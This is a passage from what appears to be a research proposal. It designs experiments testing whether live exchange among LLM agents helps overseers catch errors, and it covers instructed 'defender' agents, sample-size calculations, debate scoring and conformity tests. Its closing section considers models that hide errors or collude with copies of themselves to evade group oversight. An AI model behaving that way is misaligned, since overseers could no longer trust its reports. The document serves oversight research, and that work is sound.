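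Experimenters should score only the other two members and compare them with the same two in ordinary live exchange, because a defender that always votes wrong would lower the group's result even if it persuaded nobody. They should also check that defenders do as instructed, since a critical instruction does not always produce disagreement. When Qian told pairs of identical models to stress-test each other's positions, the models still reported leaning towards agreement in 71% of replies. The main analysis should include every group, even those whose defender failed to defend the error. A model may refuse more often when the error is obvious, so dropping those groups would bias the comparison.

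The defender should write about as much as an ordinary member, so that the effect of its persuasion isn't confused with the effect of writing more. Usman and Williamson controlled for this in their simulated social network, where honest agents saw one hostile post per round, whether from a single account or from one of four. With exposure held equal, four accounts had no reliable advantage over one.

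### What to measure

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | Share of faulty solutions for which a majority names the right step |
| False alarms | Share of sound solutions that a majority calls faulty |
| Beneficial and harmful adoption | Switches to a peer's verdict that correct or introduce a mistake, among agents that kept their verdict in self-reflection |
| Wrong unanimity | Share of items on which all three members end with the same wrong verdict |
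| Effective independent voters | Calculated from how often members are right or wrong together, before and after the exchange |
| Weaker judge's accuracy | Share of solutions that a weaker model classifies correctly after reading the group's output |
| Cost | Tokens read and written, weighted by price |

The main outcome should be the share of items on which the majority verdict is right, counting items without a majority as wrong. This share reflects both errors caught and false alarms, so a group cannot score well by flagging everything.

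The weaker judge makes the experiment a test of oversight, because it shows whether an overseer can use the result. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) keeps an answer fixed and compares judges that see peers' responses with judges that don't. Similarly, one judge here can read the solution and the group's final verdict, while another also reads the discussion. If the second judge does worse, the discussion misled it, even if the group's verdict was right.

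### Models, difficulty and tools

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) varied the size and makeup of the team, the speaking order, the number of passes and the difficulty of the task. Three factors seem most important for this experiment.

The experiment should vary model family and item difficulty. Each group should consist either of copies of one model or of models from three developers. The live and recorded conditions should use the same makeup, so that a recorded message comes from the same kind of peer as a live one. Difficulty matters because agents have few errors to correct when nearly every opening verdict is right, and few correct verdicts to draw on when nearly every one is wrong. Items that a single agent gets right about 80% of the time and items it gets right about 40% of the time would cover a useful range.

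Tools may have the largest effect on whether replies are useful. An experiment could give agents no tools, the same tool, or different tools, such as a calculator, a program runner and a search engine. When their tools differ, one agent can ask another to check a disputed step, but prerecorded replies cannot include the result of that check. If live exchange fails to beat replay even with different tools, it is unlikely to do so among identical agents with identical information.

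### How many items the experiment needs

Both conditions use the same items, so an item on which both groups are right, or both are wrong, says nothing about which condition is better. Let $p_d$ be the share of items on which exactly one of the two groups is right, and let $\delta$ be the difference in accuracy. Score an item as 1 if only the live group is right, −1 if only the replay group is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is $\delta$, the average squared score is $p_d$, and the variance is therefore $p_d-\delta^2$. The required number of items, in a formula from Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, is

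$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,(p_d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, 214 of 4,900 majority answers, or 4.4%, changed between right and wrong when agents read their peers' reasoning instead of reflecting alone. With $p_d=0.044$, detecting a 1-point difference requires $7.85\times0.0439/0.0001$, or about 3,400 items, and detecting a 3-point difference requires about 380. In the 3,400-item experiment, only the live group would be right on about 93 items, and only the replay group would be right on about 59.

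| Items on which the conditions differ | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 3,400 | 860 | 380 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 860 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,700 |

The 4.4% may be too low for harder items or longer exchanges, so a pilot of a few hundred items should come first. Some of the variation is due to chance. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same graduate-level questions three times without any peers, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed. Running each condition several times per item and averaging the results would reduce this noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that allows for repeated answers.

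Experimenters can save money by running exchanges mainly on items where the opening verdicts differ. Hao and colleagues re-ran only such questions, about a fifth of the total, so all 214 changes came from them. At that rate, 3,400 items would need opening verdicts but only about 720 would need the expensive later rounds. A random sample of the unanimous items should still go through every condition, because otherwise the experiment could not show whether exchange uncovers errors that everyone missed at first.

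Several things push the number up:

- Testing five differences instead of one, with a standard correction for multiple tests, raises 3,400 to about 5,100.
- Finding out whether the benefit differs between two halves of the items, such as easy and hard ones, takes about four times as many items as detecting an overall benefit of the same size. With 3,400 items spread over all 12 combinations of family, difficulty and tools, each combination could reliably show only differences of about 3.5 points.
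- Messages, agents and groups that share an item are not independent. The item is the unit of analysis, just as Usman and Williamson analysed 112 matched blocks of simulations instead of treating 35,616 posts as separate observations. Variants of one problem also belong together.

Sample sizes and standard errors are easy to get wrong. Kotawala describes a shortcut that multiplies the sample size for independent groups by one minus the correlation between conditions. With accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, using this shortcut with several common calculators gives 515 items, half the correct 1,028. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

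Failing to find a difference is not evidence that none exists. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, a study may detect effects smaller than the one it was designed for but will miss them more often than not. To conclude that replies add less than a point, experimenters need an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference lies within limits fixed in advance.

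*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the number of items an equivalence test needs, which comes to about 2,700 for limits of one point either way. But the formula accounts for the chance of failing at only one of the two limits, and the test has to pass at both. If the true difference is zero, 2,700 items give about a 60% chance of passing, and an 80% chance requires about 3,800.

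### How existing tools compare

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues built their benchmark to compare oversight methods by how much each method rewards honesty. They argue that the judge's accuracy is a poor measure of this, because a judge that believes everything it is told will be right whenever the model is truthful.

Their alternative is the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\top} - \log p_{\bot}.$$

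Here $p_{\top}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and $p_{\bot}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for it. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is $\log(0.8/0.6)\approx0.29$. A judge that believes every agent has a score of 0, because both probabilities are 1.

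The benchmark was demonstrated on 100 word problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using a version of the score without logarithms, which has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, a single one-sided argument 1.23, and consultancy 0.28 to 0.37. Debates of four turns did about as well as debates of two, so there was no sign that longer exchanges help, but the problems were easy and the sample was small. The benchmark also has no replay condition, so its debate and single-argument conditions differ in both the presence of an opponent and the opportunity to reply.

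The score would be a useful addition to the sixth condition. Experimenters could run each group again with the same member assigned to defend the correct verdict, and compare how much the weaker judge believes that member in each run. Doing this with both live and recorded peers would show whether replies increase the advantage of telling the truth.

Reid and colleagues propose tests for conformity in groups of agents that work for one organisation. They suggest comparing how often an agent criticises work when alone and when in a group, and varying how many peers agree, the number of rounds and the order of speaking. In one example, experimenters program an agent to advocate a chosen strategy, then count how often the other agents challenge it or merely elaborate on it. They also suggest testing whether a devil's advocate disrupts conformity.

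These tests are much cheaper than the six-condition experiment, and an organisation could run them on its own system. But counting critical remarks measures tone, which had little effect on positions in Qian's debates. The proposed tests also lack a condition in which agents read the same messages but cannot respond. Soffer and colleagues preferred scripted peers because live ones would put different pressure on each model tested. Replaying recorded messages avoids much of that problem, since any number of models can be shown the same ones.

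### Results that would count for or against live oversight

The strongest evidence for live exchange would be a lead over both versions of replay that is absent in round 1 and reaches at least one point by round 3. The number of errors caught should rise without a matching rise in false alarms, and the weaker judge should become more accurate. The lead should appear in more than one model family. Usman and Williamson found that some effects came mostly from a single model, which an average over all models would have hidden.

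Live exchange also has to beat self-reflection at equal cost. If it beats replay but loses to five agents reflecting alone, replies help, though the money is better spent on more independent attempts.

If an equivalence test showed that live exchange and replay scored within one point of each other, that would be evidence against live oversight, at least for the models and tasks tested. It would not show that peers are useless. If replay still beat claimed agreement, the best system might have reviewers write separate reports and the author read them all once. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique helped a judge about as much as a full debate, which makes this outcome fairly likely for honest critics.

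Mixed results are harder to act on. Live exchange might raise accuracy but also make unanimous wrong verdicts more common, as it did in two of the three models that Batra and colleagues tested. An overseer would then need to see the opening verdicts as well as the final one. If one defender is enough to eliminate the gain, live exchange is suitable only where the overseer has other reasons to trust every member.

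### What could still go wrong

Random assignment shows the effect of putting agents into a live exchange, but not which part of the exchange caused it. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who both talk to a deliberately rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation and the troll escalates it, so the same assignment produces two different conversations.

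Groups of agents have the same problem. Exchanges with many objections may end in more mistakes because difficult items provoke more objections. To find out whether a particular objection helped, experimenters would have to return to the saved point just before it and continue the exchange twice, once with the objection and once without it.

The defender is another weak point, because it acts dishonestly only when instructed to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models imitating misaligned behaviour reasonably well. A model with its own reasons to hide an error might choose more carefully when to do so, or cooperate with a copy of itself in the same group. The experiment also measures average performance, and a method with a good average could still miss a rare error that causes most of the harm.

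The models do not learn during the experiment. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn during training were no better than having no critic, so live exchange could be more or less useful in training than in a single test.

Finally, every item needs a known answer so that experimenters can score the verdicts. But overseers most need help with work that has no answer key, where an objection may be a matter of judgement and a group can argue for many rounds with nothing to settle the dispute. One partial remedy is to use problems that were too hard to check when the agents reviewed them but that a proof assistant or a later experiment has since settled.
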